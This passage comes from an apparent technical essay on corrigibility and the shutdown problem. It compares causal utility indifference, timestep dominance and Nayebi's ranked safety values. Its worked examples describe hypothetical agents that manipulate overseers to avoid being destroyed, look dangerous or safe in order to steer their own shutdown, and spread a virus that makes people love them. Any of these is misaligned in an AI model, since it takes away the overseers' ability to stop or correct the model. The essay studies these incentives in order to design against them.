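Jessica Taylor pointed out two further problems with causal indifference in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. Taylor's version makes the interventions physical. A hidden mechanism randomly does one of three things. Very rarely, it blocks the button so that nobody can press it. Equally rarely, it presses the button itself. Otherwise, it does nothing. The agent's utility counts only the two rare cases, in which the overseer's wishes have no effect on the button.

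The agent therefore plans as if those cases were the only ones, and it will accept bad bets. Suppose both of its rewards count money, and overseers really stop it 1 percent of the time. Someone offers a bet that pays the agent 3 if it receives a stop instruction and costs it 2 if it doesn't. With equal weights on the two instructions, the bet adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the agent's score, so the agent accepts, even though it will lose 1.95 on average.

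The other problem is that an overseer who tries to press a blocked button may then try to stop the agent by other means, which in Taylor's example include bombs. Suppose 30 percent of overseers want to stop the agent and would destroy it if the button failed, reducing its normal reward from 10 to 0. Its average reward under do(H=1) is then 7. Preventing those attacks, for instance by manipulating the overseers, would raise the average to 10. The agent would therefore give up as much as 3 units of reward to prevent them, although it has no incentive to influence the button itself.

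Counting only the cases in which the overseer intends to let the agent continue would not solve this. The first term would become E[R_N | H*=1, do(H=1)]. By the consistency condition, this equals E[R_N | H=1], the conditional average that utility indifference uses, so the agent would again have a reason to manage the news. Recording intentions makes the choice between the two methods clearer, but we still have to make it.

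### Indifference and sensible bets

Bad bets are not just a fault of Taylor's die. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can satisfy two attractive conditions in every situation without having circular preferences:

- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions give the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
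- *Weak indifference*: if one action has higher expected utility than another when shutdown happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, whatever the two actions do to the chance of shutdown.

The original proof concerns bets on a war, with a courier who may persuade a king to surrender. A commenter translated it into a choice about shutdown. The agent can look safe or dangerous to its overseers, and it can prepare either to continue or to stop:

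| Action | Utility if it continues | Utility if stopped | Chance of continuing | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: looks dangerous, prepares to continue | 1.0 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| B: looks dangerous, prepares to stop | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| C: looks safe, prepares to stop | 0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| D: looks safe, prepares to continue | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

A and B give the same chance of shutdown, so the agent must prefer B, which has the higher expected utility. C is better than B whether or not the agent is stopped, so by weak indifference the agent must prefer C to B. Sane pure bets then requires it to prefer D to C. But A is better than D in both cases, so weak indifference requires it to prefer A to D. The agent's preferences are therefore cyclic: it prefers B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D.

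An ordinary maximiser does not satisfy weak indifference. It prefers B or D to the others, accepting 0.1 less utility under either outcome to get the chance of shutdown that suits its preparations. Causal indifference does not satisfy sane pure bets. If the utilities in the table are also the averages when someone sets the instruction from outside, A and C each score 1.0, and B and D each score 0.8. The agent therefore chooses A or C, with a true expected utility of 0.1.

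Drawing the instruction from its default distribution only partly solves the problem. Suppose the default action looks safe, so overseers let the agent continue 90 percent of the time. Among actions that also look safe, the agent chooses well, because D scores 0.8 and C scores 0.1. But A scores highest, at 0.9, so the agent prepares to continue while looking dangerous, and overseers then stop it 90 percent of the time.

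The proof doesn't depend on couplings, because both conditions compare averages. It leaves open which condition a corrigible agent should violate. The commenter thought sane pure bets was the wrong requirement. For example, an agent asked to improve human intelligence might compare careful medical studies with a virus that also makes people love the agent. If nobody would press the button in either case, and the virus worked sooner, sane pure bets would favour the virus. The post recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in limited and predictable ways.

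### Definitions without counterfactuals

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes keeping weak indifference and dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. The agent would have preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, but none between outcomes with different shutdown times. Lacking a preference is different from finding two options equally good, because a slight improvement to one of two equally good options would settle the choice. Someone unable to choose between careers as an accountant and a clown might still be unable to choose if the accountant's salary rose slightly.

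The agent also follows a principle that Thornley calls timestep dominance. It prefers one action to another if the first gives at least as much expected utility for every possible time of shutdown, and more for at least one. In Thornley's example, leaving the shutdown button alone gives a utility of 1 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, and the chance of early shutdown is 90 percent. Blocking the button lowers both utilities by 1 but reduces the chance of early shutdown to 10 percent. An ordinary maximiser would block the button, because that raises expected utility from 1.2 to 1.8. Thornley's agent leaves it alone, because that gives more utility whether shutdown comes early or late.

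If we treat being stopped in the table above as early shutdown, dominance rules out B and D, and Thornley's agent has no preference between A and C. Both options have an expected utility of only 0.1, so in this example the agent is no more useful than a causally indifferent one. But Thornley's agent violates sane pure bets by having no preference between A and B, whereas the causally indifferent agent does so by preferring the worse bet.

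Timestep dominance contains no cross-world quantity, but it can also lead an agent to manage the news because it uses conditional averages. Take the earlier agent that could build an arm to press its own button when a coin lands tails. Suppose overseers sometimes press the button early, when the agent has earned nothing. If there is no early shutdown, the agent averages 10 with the arm and 5 without it. If building the arm doesn't reduce what the agent has at an early shutdown, building it dominates. If building it does reduce that amount, neither option dominates, and the principle doesn't settle the choice. Thornley's two principles also don't ensure that every new agent the agent builds can be stopped, though an exact copy would have the same preferences.

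Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent five ranked values instead of making it indifferent. In order of priority, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the shutdown switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. Each has a separate utility function, and the higher values are weighted heavily enough that no gain on the task can compensate for violating them. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch usable, and says only true things. The agent gives up sane pure bets by design, since it turns down a more rewarding action that requires lying.

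Truthfulness deals with part of the problem of the uninformed overseer. But the agent gets the full truthfulness score as long as it sends no false messages, so an agent that sends an empty message scores as well as one that explains everything.

Nayebi's impact penalty uses a baseline of inaction, which the paper calls counterfactual. In the 2025 version, the baseline is the agent's present beliefs. In the February 2026 workshop version, it is what the agent would expect after one step of doing nothing. If an office is about to close, the chance that someone can reach the switch might fall from 90 to 60 percent even if the agent does nothing. The 2025 baseline would penalise the agent for that drop, but the 2026 baseline would not.

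Both versions compare two averages, so they pass the coupling test. But like the penalty on the net shift in overseers' decisions, they would miss an action that repaired the switch in 10 percent of cases and broke it in another 10 percent.

Nayebi also proves that if the agent learns the five values imperfectly, the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the size of the errors. With task rewards between −1 and 1, weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the most favourable value for the one remaining constant, a total error of 0.01 would mean a probability of at most about 1.7 percent. Designers could compare this limit with trial results, although the errors would be difficult to measure.

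### Responsibility after an incident

Questions about a past incident are harder to rewrite because investigators want to know about one case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that simulate their surroundings, describes the usual method for attributing an outcome to a decision. The system replays the episode with one decision changed and all the background circumstances held fixed, so that the comparison isolates the effect of that decision.

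A random draw does change the circumstances. If an overseer in the persuasion trial received the persuasive message and let the agent run, and harm followed, a draw from the responses to the neutral message would describe a different overseer. The range for the original overseer would still be 57 to 100 percent. A simulator that held the circumstances fixed would have the same problem as the simulated overseer, whose answers depended on its sampler.

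A regulator could avoid asking whether the persuasive message changed this overseer's mind by judging the company's conduct instead. The company knew, or could have known, that the message would raise the share of overseers who let the agent run by 28 percentage points. A fine for creating that risk can be based on only the two rates from the trial. A court that has to decide whether the victim would have been harmed but for the message still needs the counterfactual. The company can make that question easier to answer by recording, before each message, what the overseer intends to do. If an overseer intended to stop the agent, and overseers with that intention almost always do so after a neutral message, the probability that the message changed that overseer's decision falls within a narrow range.
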